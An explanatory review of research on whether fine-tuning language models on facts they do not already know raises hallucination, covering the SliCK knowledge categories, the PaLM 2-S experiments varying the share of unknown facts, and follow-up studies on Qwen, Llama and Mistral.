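# Does fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know make it hallucinate more?

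## The question and how it is measured

A large language model picks up most of its facts in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. It may well respond to a question with a list of further questions, because ordinary text often continues that way (Goldberg, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model further on prompts paired with answers to imitate. Human writers or other language models write the answers, generally without any way of telling which facts the base model already has.

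Closed-book question answering is a common way to test what a model has retained. The model receives a question, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?", without any documents or access to search. If it correctly answers "Punta Gorda" (the district is in Belize), the answer came from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

If the fine-tuning data contain many questions of this kind, including some whose answers the base model did not know, does the fine-tuned model get more questions wrong that it could have answered before? *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of unknown questions in a controlled experiment and found that it does, mainly when training runs long. People had already suspected this for a few years.

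### The conjecture

Training a model to state facts it does not know may teach it to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. This could happen even if every answer in the training data is true.

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021), a forum post about training a model to imitate human demonstrations, contains an early version of the argument. The human may know something, h, that the model does not. Since the model cannot condition on h, the best it can do is match the average of the human's behaviour over the possible values of h, P(x) = Σ P(x|h)P(h). Sampling from that average is the same as guessing a value of h and then acting as though one had observed it. The model therefore acts as confidently as the human, even though it is guessing what the human knew. Gao adds that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed.

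John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to fine-tuning on questions and answers in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He pictured the pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph already contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to output a fact it holds. If the graph doesn't contain the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. Schulman expected this to affect small models trained on ChatGPT's output especially, because ChatGPT has a larger graph.

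Goldberg restated the talk's argument and distinguished two possible outcomes of training a model on an answer it does not know. The model may memorise that one question-answer pair, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise from the pair and learn to make things up. One commenter objected that the argument seems to assume that fine-tuning leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. If training updates all the weights, the commenter argued, the model learns the new fact much as it would have in pretraining, and nobody says that pretraining teaches a model to lie. Another commenter asked for evidence, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models with supervised fine-tuning alone hallucinated less than the base models. Both objections are fair, and settling them requires experiments. The only way to tell whether a model memorises or generalises is to test it on held-out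 questions, which are questions about facts that do not appear in the fine-tuning data.

### Questions from Wikidata

Most of the experiments use questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* to test systems that search for documents. They chose 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and wrote a question template for each. The template for place of birth is "Where was [E] born?", where [E] stands for the subject's name. They drew the triples from T-REx, a collection that pairs each triple with a Wikipedia sentence that supports it, and sampled up to 1,000 per relation for evaluation.

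Because of the Wikipedia link, pretraining text that includes Wikipedia probably contains most of these facts at least once. An "unknown" fact in this dataset is therefore often one that appeared in the model's pretraining text but that the model cannot produce.

Gekhman and colleagues picked 12 of the relations at random for fine-tuning and testing, and kept 7 others for a separate test on relations absent from the fine-tuning data. They dropped questions with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the data. They also removed every training example that shared a subject or an object with the test set, to prevent test answers from leaking into the fine-tuning data.

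They grade answers by exact match, so an answer counts as correct only if it agrees with the dataset's answer word for word. An answer that matches is almost certainly correct, but a correct answer can fail, as "New York City" does when the dataset has "New York". To see how often this happens, they read 100 answers that had failed. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the dataset's answer.

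### Sorting facts by sampled answers

To identify which facts a model does not know, Gekhman and colleagues use a method they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They assume that a model knows the answer to a question if it produces that answer when asked.

The base model has not been trained to answer questions, so each prompt shows it the format with four solved questions from the same relation, followed by the question being tested (a "4-shot" prompt). The choice of examples can change the answer, so the procedure uses ten different random sets. For each of the ten prompts, the model gives one greedy answer, taking the most probable next token at every step (temperature 0). It then gives 16 answers at temperature 0.5, randomly sampling each token from the 40 most probable. This produces 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and more than 15 million answers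 for the whole dataset.

P_Correct(q, a; M, T) estimates how likely model M is to give the correct answer a to question q at temperature T. At T = 0, it is the fraction of the 10 greedy answers that are correct, and at T > 0, it is the fraction of the 160 sampled answers that are correct. These two fractions determine each question's category. The examples below come from the study, and their category labels apply to the model it used, Google's PaLM 2-S.

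| Category | Greedy answers (T = 0) | Sampled answers (T > 0) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct = 1 | any value | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct between 0 and 1 | any value | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct = 0 | P_Correct > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 | P_Correct = 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

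Suppose none of the 10 greedy answers to a question are correct, but 3 of the 160 sampled answers are. P_Correct is then 0 at temperature 0 and 3/160, about 1.9%, at temperatures above 0, so the fact is WeaklyKnown. One correct greedy answer would have made it MaybeKnown, and no correct answers of either kind would have made it Unknown. Facts in every category except Unknown count as "known".

For PaLM 2-S, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The Unknown share varies widely between relations. In the training data, it is about 5% for questions asking which country a place is in and 53% for questions asking where a person was born.

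### How far to trust the Unknown label

A finite number of samples will miss some facts. If the model produces the right answer with probability 1% on each independent sample, the chance that all 160 samples miss it and the fact is classed as Unknown is 0.99^160, or about 20%. The chance can be higher when samples aren't independent, and here they come in ten batches that each share a prompt. If the model gives the right answer half the time under one prompt in fifty and never under the rest, its average rate is still 1%, but the chance that none of the ten prompts is one that works is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The number of prompts therefore matters as well as the number of samples, and Gekhman and colleagues found that the Unknown category was less clean when they used fewer than ten prompts.

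It is also easy to make the opposite error and count a lucky guess as knowledge. If the correct answer is "journalist" and a model that is guessing common occupations gives it in 2% of its samples, the model would be right at least once in 160 samples about 96% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues take one correct answer as a sign of some association with the fact, but luck seems as good an explanation for WeaklyKnown facts in relations with few plausible answers.

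They checked the Unknown label by testing models after fine-tuning. No Unknown test question has its answer in the training data, so a fine-tuned model should fail nearly all of them. Across five fine-tuned models, each measured at its best point and again at the end of training, accuracy on these questions stayed between 0.4% and 3.2%. Accuracy on the other categories also followed the intended order. The model trained on the natural mix of categories scored 98.0% on HighlyKnown questions at its best point, 67.6% on MaybeKnown, 14.1% on WeaklyKnown and 1.8% on Unknown. An alternative method, which asks the model whether the correct answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True", was worse at identifying unknown questions. When it marked a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered many more of them correctly.

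The check rules out the possibility that exact match put many facts into Unknown only because the model words its answers differently from the dataset. If it had, the model should have answered many of those questions correctly after fine-tuning, which teaches the dataset's wording. The check is weaker evidence against missed facts of the 1% kind. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that at most about 3% of the Unknown labels are wrong, but this assumes that a fine-tuned model would answer every mislabelled question correctly. It answers only 14.1% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly. If the mislabelled facts behave like those, an accuracy of 1.8% on Unknown questions is consistent with about one Unknown label in eight being wrong.

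Later studies do not always use the full procedure. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran each question 20 times with three solved examples in the prompt. If the model has a 1% chance of getting a fact right on each independent try, it has an 82% chance of missing it on all 20, so their Unknown category is looser than the original. They compensate by discarding MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts, which leaves only facts the model always got right and facts it never got right.

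More sampling would not remove the problem, because a model can hold information that it almost never outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) took about 1,700 EntityQuestions items and drew 1,000 answers to each from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It paired correct answers with plausible wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. Scores from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations showed on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than scores based only on the model's output probabilities. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it, so SliCK would classify those facts as Unknown.

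How a model is asked also affects which facts it can recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before answering helps a model correctly answer simple factual questions that it otherwise almost never gets right, even though these questions have no steps to reason through. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and reports that frontier models fail to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answer directly, but only 11–12% when they think first. It attributes most of these models' remaining errors to failed recall rather than missing facts.

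"Unknown" therefore means that the model did not produce the fact in a short, direct answer within the allotted tries. This definition suits fine-tuning experiments fairly well, because the fine-tuning examples require the same kind of answer. It suits the conjecture less well, because the conjecture is about facts the model does not have, and some Unknown examples may train the model to produce facts it already has. Those examples probably behave more like known ones, in which case including them in the Unknown group makes the measured harm too small.

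### Invented people

The other way to be sure a fact is new to a model is to make it up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, using a format adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023). Each person has a unique name and six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence), none of which can be inferred from the others. The biographies present these attributes in random order and with varied wording. A model cannot know anything about a person absent from its training text, so there is no need to sample its answers to check.

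Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, start instead from models that have already had ordinary pretraining, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Each of their invented people has a birth year, death year, major and university. They continue the pretraining on one group of these people, so that its facts are known before fine-tuning, and hold back a second group, whose facts stay unknown until fine-tuning. A third group, which supplies the test questions, is included in the continued pretraining but not in fine-tuning. They too grade by exact match, and they add EntityQuestions as an outside test on real facts.

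Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts in their experiment but decided against it. If both subject and object are invented, the experiment covers only a small part of real cases, because a model has usually seen the subject in training and lacks only the detail. Attaching a false object to a real subject is worse, because teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London may overwrite something it knows rather than add something new. Using real facts leaves some uncertainty about which ones the model already knows. Inventing people removes that uncertainty, but facts about them may not behave like facts about real people. A result that appears in both kinds of experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a result from only one.

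### Three meanings of "hallucination"

Gekhman et al. and Dang et al. measure hallucination by the drop in accuracy on held-out questions, compared with a model fine-tuned on different data or trained less. Kaplan et al. define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Zucchet et al. use the word for confident predictions about people the model has never seen. From here on, "hallucination" without a qualifier has Kaplan et al.'s meaning.

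The third usage needs its own measure because the model has no way to know the correct answer. When it sees an unfamiliar name, it should spread its prediction over the possible values according to how common they are. Suppose there are 200 equally common universities. A model that gives each the same probability has an expected loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth) of ln 200, about 5.3. If it instead puts 90% on one university for no reason and splits the rest evenly, its expected loss is about 7.6. Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a loss above that of the evenly spread prediction. It appears during their pretraining, before any fine-tuning on new people, so a model can hallucinate in this sense without having lost any of its old facts.

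The first two usages are more closely related, and Gekhman and colleagues argue that one can be inferred from the other. The test questions can be divided into those whose answers the base model knew and those whose answers it did not. The fine-tuning data contain none of the answers, so every fine-tuned model fails on nearly all of the second group. That group makes up 33% of their test set, and accuracy on it is at most 3.2%, so it can contribute only about one percentage point to total accuracy. Any larger gap between two fine-tuned models must come from questions whose answers the base model knew. Because these models always give an answer, lower accuracy then means more false statements about things the model could have got right.

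Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more hallucination if a model can decline to answer. A model that replies "I don't know" to half the questions loses accuracy without stating anything false. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know", they therefore had to report the share of questions it answered separately from its accuracy on those questions.

Even for a model that always answers, the change in overall accuracy combines new errors with new correct answers. If fine-tuning turns 15 correct answers in 100 into wrong ones and 5 wrong ones into correct ones, accuracy falls by only 10 percentage points. Some errors on "Known" facts may also predate fine-tuning, because the category includes WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model got wrong in every greedy answer. Kaplan and colleagues avoid most of these problems by testing only on HighlyKnown facts, where nearly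 every error is new. Dang and colleagues do something similar by testing on facts they put into the model themselves.

None of these accuracy measures shows whether a fact the model no longer gives has been erased from its weights or is still stored there. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases as hallucination. Users can't tell them apart, but the two cases would need different fixes.

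## The experiment that varied the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, many times, varying the share of training facts that the model did not already know (Unknown facts) from 0 to 100%. They held the amount of data and the mix of questions constant, so neither could explain differences in accuracy between the fine-tuned models.

### Building the training sets

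Every training set contains 6,142 question-answer pairs from the same 12 relations. Gekhman and colleagues wanted to be able to fill a whole set from any single SliCK category without changing the mix of relations, so each relation supplies only as many questions as its smallest category holds. For example, "Where is [E] located?" has 3,071 Unknown facts in the training data but only 553 HighlyKnown ones, so it supplies 553 questions. "Who is [E] married to?" supplies 1,087, and "What is [E] famous for?" supplies 222. The 12 minimums add up to 6,142, out of the 81,700 facts the researchers had sorted.

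When a set mixes Known and Unknown facts, the share of Unknown facts is the same for every relation. Birthplaces are Unknown far more often than countries are, so if the Unknown facts had been drawn from all relations together, a set with more of them would also have had more questions about birthplaces. Either difference could then have affected accuracy.

Training updates all of the model's weights and runs for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each update uses 128 examples, so there are 48 updates per epoch and about 2,400 in total. After each epoch, Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy on a development set, separate from the training and test questions. They then compared models at two main points. The early-stopping model is the one with the highest development accuracy, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. The convergence model is the one after epoch 50, when it answers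 every training question correctly. The test set has 10,481 questions from the same 12 relations. The conclusions were the same with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

### More unknown facts, lower accuracy

Accuracy fell as the Unknown share rose, whatever the length of training, and longer training made the fall steeper. A model trained on half Known and half Unknown facts scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. A model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% and 25.8%. (No model could score much above 67%, because a third of the test questions are themselves Unknown.)

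Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training sets. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven of the dataset's 12 unused relations, excluding five that were too similar to the training relations. For example, they excluded "Where did [E] die?" because answering it may draw on the same knowledge as "Where was [E] born?". Accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points on the seven relations, compared with up to 14 on the training relations. Learning unknown locations can therefore make a model worse at saying who founded a company, though its accuracy falls less than on other questions about locations.

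Because each relation had the same share of Unknown facts, this design cannot distinguish the effect of the overall share from the effect of the share within one kind of question. Dang and colleagues separated the two by replacing between 5% and 100% of the facts of one type (such as university majors) with unknown ones, while leaving the other types fully known. When they kept the remaining known facts of the altered type, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated, then sharply. When they deleted those known facts, so that the model saw only unknown examples of that type, accuracy dropped steeply even if the unknown facts were few. They found the same pattern with real facts from EntityQuestions.

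A small number of unknown facts can thus lower accuracy a lot if they are the only training examples for their type of question, so the overall percentage of unknown facts is a poor guide to the risk. Deleting the known facts also leaves the model with fewer examples of that type of question, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the finding fits the results for PaLM 2-S, where accuracy at convergence was 13 points lower with all Unknown examples than with half. At 100% Unknown, no relation has any Known examples left.

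### Harmful or merely useless?

The training sets are all the same size, so every Unknown example replaces a Known one. A set that is half Unknown has 3,071 Known examples instead of 6,142. A model trained on it is less accurate, which shows that Unknown examples help less than Known ones. But the Unknown examples might have no effect at all, and the model might do worse only because it had fewer Known examples to learn from.

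Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the Unknown examples were harmful or merely useless by deleting them from each mixed set and training a new model on what remained. A set with 25% Unknown facts, for example, shrinks to 75% of its size, or about 4,600 examples, all Known. The new model should score the same as the original if the Unknown examples are merely useless, and higher if they are harmful.

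At early stopping, the models trained with and without the Unknown examples performed almost equally at every share. At convergence, the model trained with them was worse, and the gap grew in proportion to their share. The comparison can't be made at 100% Unknown, because deleting the Unknown examples would leave nothing to train on.

Deleting the Unknown examples also shortens training, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Fifty epochs on half the data means half as many weight updates, so the model that kept its Unknown examples might have done worse merely because it trained for longer. However, long training does little damage by itself when the facts are Known. The model trained on the set with no Unknown facts sees all 6,142 examples and gets all 2,400 updates, yet its accuracy at convergence is only slightly below its accuracy at early stopping.

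Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% in the first epochs and ended at 78%. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%. This shows the harm more clearly than the original experiment, because nearly every error on HighlyKnown facts is one the model did not make before fine-tuning.

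Both deletion experiments show that the Unknown examples cause the loss, but not which property of those examples is responsible. For instance, facts that a model cannot produce tend to be about obscure people and places, and they also take longer to learn.

### Training on one category at a time

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on sets drawn from a single category, again with 6,142 examples each. They used another set with the natural mix of categories, in which roughly a third of the facts are Unknown. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, first at early stopping and then at convergence. The columns divide the test questions by category.

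| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
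| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

When the model was trained on Unknown facts alone, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8% by convergence.

The breakdown also shows that gains on lesser-known facts offset some of the losses on better-known ones. Between early stopping and convergence, the model trained on Unknown facts lost about 980 correct answers on the 2,464 HighlyKnown questions and 440 on the 2,699 MaybeKnown questions, but gained about 200 on the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions. The overall score fell by 11.7 points, and would have fallen by 13.6 without those gains.

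Which facts lose the most accuracy depends on the training set. With Unknown facts alone, accuracy fell 40 points on HighlyKnown questions and 16 on MaybeKnown ones. With the natural mix, it fell 2.5 points on HighlyKnown questions and 5.9 on MaybeKnown ones. Kaplan and colleagues also saw a larger drop on MaybeKnown facts when they trained on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, with accuracy ending about 21 points below its starting level on MaybeKnown facts and about 13 points below on HighlyKnown ones. They suggest that facts the model recalls only under some prompts are more fragile. This does not hold for training on Unknown facts alone, probably because that set contains no well-known facts and so does not exercise the model's recall of them.

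Training on WeaklyKnown facts also does harm, though less than training on Unknown ones. Training on WeaklyKnown facts alone cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%, so the harm is not limited to facts that SliCK labels Unknown. However, some facts were probably labeled WeaklyKnown because the model made a lucky guess, so part of this harm may come from facts that the model did not know at all.

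Gekhman and colleagues checked these differences by splitting the test questions into 100 random groups and comparing the models' accuracy across them. The decline from early stopping to convergence was statistically significant for every training set except MaybeKnown. This check accounts for chance in the choice of test questions but not for chance in training, which could make a second run on the same data come out somewhat differently.

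### Why the best-known facts are not the best training data

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, even though the model knows HighlyKnown facts best. The two fine-tuned models were practically equal on HighlyKnown questions. On MaybeKnown questions, the model trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 69.9% and the one trained on HighlyKnown facts scored 60.1%, which accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.1 points between them overall.

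Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs MaybeKnown examples in training to handle such facts well at test time. A HighlyKnown example shows the model the answer format, but the model would have given that fact under any prompt. A MaybeKnown example trains it to produce a fact that it would sometimes have missed, and this appears to carry over to other facts of the same sort. The training set can include other kinds of examples too. The natural mix scored 43.5% at early stopping, statistically indistinguishable from the 43.6% for MaybeKnown examples alone, although it fell further behind by convergence.

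Gekhman and colleagues also use this result to argue against a hypothesis that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, after building a capable assistant by fine-tuning on only 1,000 good examples. The hypothesis is that a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style or format for talking to users. If fine-tuning did nothing more, 6,142 HighlyKnown examples should have been more than enough to teach a format as simple as one short answer. Gekhman and colleagues agree that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining, but argue that the choice of fine-tuning examples also affects how much of it the model can use.

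The MaybeKnown result has held up with other models and another way of sorting facts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge from Token*, had models complete sentences about locations, built from EntityQuestions facts with 21 templates per relation. They sorted the facts into five groups by how often the model completed them correctly, then fine-tuned for one epoch on 1,920 facts from a single group. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 reached its highest accuracy, 57.5%, after training on facts it had completed correctly more than a quarter but at most half of the time. Training on the best-known group gave 53.9%, and training on facts it never completed correctly gave 45.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version produced the same order, with 54.9%, 51.8% and 40.8%. (These scores give each of the five groups of test questions equal weight,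 so they are not comparable with the 43.6% above.) The gaps between these training groups are larger than the variation between repeated runs on several randomly drawn training sets.

Kaplan and colleagues report a related drawback of training only on the best-known facts. Accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 15 to 17% before training to 4 or 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, but stayed near 14% when the training set also contained Unknown facts. Keeping only the best-known facts in the training set therefore protects most of the model's knowledge, but may lose some of the facts it could only just recall.

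### Is unknown data harmless in a short run?

In the deletion experiment, Unknown examples mixed with Known ones neither helped nor hurt at early stopping. But in the single-category table, the model trained only on Unknown facts is 3 points behind the HighlyKnown model at early stopping and 6 points behind the MaybeKnown model. Without Known examples, it has had no practice at recalling facts it already knows.

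The early gap is wider in other models. *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) followed the same protocol with the same 12 relations and compared training on only Known facts with training on only Unknown ones. At early stopping, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 40.3% with Known facts and 28.3% with Unknown ones. This 12-point gap grew to 13.7 points by convergence, and Mistral-7B's grew from 14.9 to 16.5. Most of the difference in these models was already present at early stopping, whereas in PaLM 2-S most of the damage from Unknown facts came late in training.

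One possible reason is the size of the training sets. Gong and colleagues used about 28,000 examples for Llama, over four times as many as Gekhman and colleagues did, so even a single epoch takes more than 200 weight updates. The comparison also lacks a version with Unknown examples deleted from a mixture, so it cannot separate harm caused by unknown facts from the effect of having less practice on known ones. The result suggests that early stopping does not make a training set of unknown facts as good as one of known facts.

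### What the drop in accuracy measures

The breakdown by category supports using test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, since nearly all the lost answers come from the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown groups. But each model answers only in the bare question format it was trained on, and a different prompt might recover some of the missing facts.

Gong and colleagues tested this by adding solved examples with short written reasoning to the prompt at test time. At convergence, the Llama model trained on Unknown facts rose from 24.8% to 39.0%, and the one trained on Known facts rose from 38.5% to 42.2%, so the gap shrank from 13.7 points to about 3. They report whichever of three prompt sets worked best for the model trained on Unknown facts, which somewhat inflates that model's score. Even so, a gain of 14 points is hard to explain if training had erased the facts from the weights. Much of the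 drop seems to be a failure to recall facts in response to a plain question. This still counts as hallucination, but it may be easier to reverse than a true loss of knowledge.

### Limits of the original design

Gekhman and colleagues name three main limits. One is that they used a single model, PaLM 2-S, because repeating the experiment takes a lot of computation. Each new model needs its own sorting of the facts, followed by many runs of 50 epochs. Later experiments on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models have removed much of the doubt about whether the basic effect occurs in other models.

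Their answers were also only a few words long, which made grading reliable. But a developer cannot directly apply the same sorting to a paragraph that contains ten claims, only some of which the model knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) later addressed this by splitting each training answer into individual claims and testing the base model on each one.

Finally, the training sets contained only factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning also includes tasks such as summarising or writing code, and most of its examples may not require an obscure fact. Gekhman and colleagues left such tasks out because they would have added uncounted new facts, defeating the purpose of controlling the share. Their percentages therefore do not translate directly to a real instruction dataset. A training set in which half the facts are Unknown differs from one in which half the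 examples contain an unknown fact somewhere in a long answer.

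## Unknown facts are learned later, and accuracy falls as they are learned

Unknown examples barely hurt PaLM 2-S's accuracy at early stopping but hurt it considerably by epoch 50. To see what changed in between, Gekhman and colleagues tested the model on its training questions after every epoch. They counted an example as fitted once the model answered its question correctly.

In the run on half Known and half Unknown facts, the model fits the Known examples quickly. When accuracy on the development set peaks, the model has fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Development accuracy then declines as the model fits the rest over the remaining epochs.

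With the other mixtures too, the model had fitted most Known examples but few Unknown ones at early stopping. This explains why deleting the Unknown examples made no difference at that point.

### How much slower unknown facts are

Part of the gap follows from how SliCK defines its categories. The model only has to learn the question format to fit a HighlyKnown example, but it has to learn a new association between a subject and an answer to fit an Unknown one. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models struggle to take in new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to use the facts they already have. The curves support the second claim better than the first, since the model eventually learns every Unknown fact in its training set.

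Other models learn in the same order, but at different speeds. Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on questions about invented people. After three epochs, it correctly answered over 95% of the known training questions but only about half of the unknown ones, and it needed up to 20 epochs to pass 95% on those. Epochs are a poor unit for comparing studies because they vary in length. One epoch is 48 weight updates in the PaLM 2-S experiment and 1,000 in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, who used more examples and smaller batches.

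Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) give the most detailed measurements of how quickly a model learns individual facts, in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the code numbers of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs of disease in which "ataxia" is HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term at temperature 1 and noted whether any was correct, which is similar to how SliCK separates Known from Unknown facts. During training, they recorded the first epoch at which the model gave each code correctly.

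The model took 2.9 epochs on average to learn codes it had sometimes produced before training, and 11.4 epochs to learn the others. By epoch 20 it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. The average of 11.4 is probably too low, because about 30% of that group was still unlearned when training stopped. Within the first group, codes that appeared in at least 10% of the model's samples before training took 1.0 epoch on average, and codes that appeared less often took 3.4.

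Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that a weak association narrows the search, so training can raise the probability of an answer the model already finds somewhat likely instead of having to single out one code among a great many. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it by examining the model's internals. The exact learning speeds may not carry over to ordinary questions, since a code number is harder to guess than a country. Judging by the reported percentages, only about 60 of the 800 terms were in the faster group. They also used only one set of training settings and trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

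Models may never learn some of their training examples. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models, then tested them on their own training data, rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Across ten datasets, the models had not learned an average of 15.3% of the examples after the training loss settled. One of the five causes the researchers identified was missing background knowledge. Others included contradictions in the data and later examples overwriting earlier ones.

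Xue and colleagues found that more fine-tuning hardly helped on examples where the base model lacked the knowledge. Going from 2 to 10 epochs raised the share learned from 65.3% to 66.8% on a set of medical questions, and the gains in law, finance and technology were similarly small. When the team continued pretraining the model on documents about the missing topics before fine-tuning it, the medical figure rose to 82.1%.

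This seems to conflict with the PaLM 2-S runs, in which the model fitted all its training examples, but those runs lasted 50 epochs and tested each question in the form used for training. Xue and colleagues trained on free-form answers and tested with multiple choice, so a model could have memorised an answer and still picked the wrong option. Their result is consistent with the early part of the PaLM 2-S runs, when most Unknown facts were still unlearned after 5 to 10 epochs. It also suggests that models fit Unknown facts slowly partly because they lack background knowledge, though the added documents may have contained some of the answers.

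### Why the harm looks like overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The half-and-half run does this after its development accuracy peaks, and Gekhman and colleagues describe the harm from Unknown examples as a form of overfitting.

Fitting the training data perfectly is not enough to cause the decline, since the model trained only on Known facts also reaches 100% accuracy on its training set but loses very little on the test set. The decline also depends on which facts the model has to learn. For this reason, and because the training answers are true, the usual account of overfitting does not easily explain this experiment. In that account, the model memorises accidental features of its training data and wrongly applies them elsewhere.

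A developer who tracks only overall training accuracy could easily continue such a run for too long, because the half-and-half model answers only around half of its training questions correctly when development accuracy peaks. Nearly all the remaining improvement in training accuracy would come from Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy would fall as the model learned them.

Accuracy can also fall early in training. When every training example of one type was about unknown, invented people, Dang and colleagues saw accuracy on that type collapse within the first epoch.

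### A regression on fitted examples

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression, an equation that predicts test accuracy from the number of fitted examples of each kind:

Accuracy = b0 + b_kn · (N_kn/|D|) + b_unk · (N_unk/|D|)

N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has fitted so far, and |D| is the size of the training set, 6,142. The researchers recorded both counts and the test accuracy after each epoch, then pooled the records from all the mixtures to estimate the three coefficients. They estimated the coefficients separately for questions from the 12 training relations and for questions from the seven relations absent from training.

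| Test questions | b0 | b_kn | b_unk | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training relations | 36.9 | 7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| Relations absent from training | 36.2 | 3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the equation accounts for. On the training relations, fitting a Known example raises predicted accuracy by nearly as much as fitting an Unknown one lowers it. Fitting 61 more Unknown facts, about one percent of the training set, lowers predicted accuracy by about 0.08 percentage points.

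At convergence, the model has fitted everything, so N_kn/|D| and N_unk/|D| are both 0.5 in the half-and-half set. The equation predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4% there, and the measured accuracy was 38.8%. For the all-Unknown set, it predicts 36.9 − 8.3 = 28.6%, and the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

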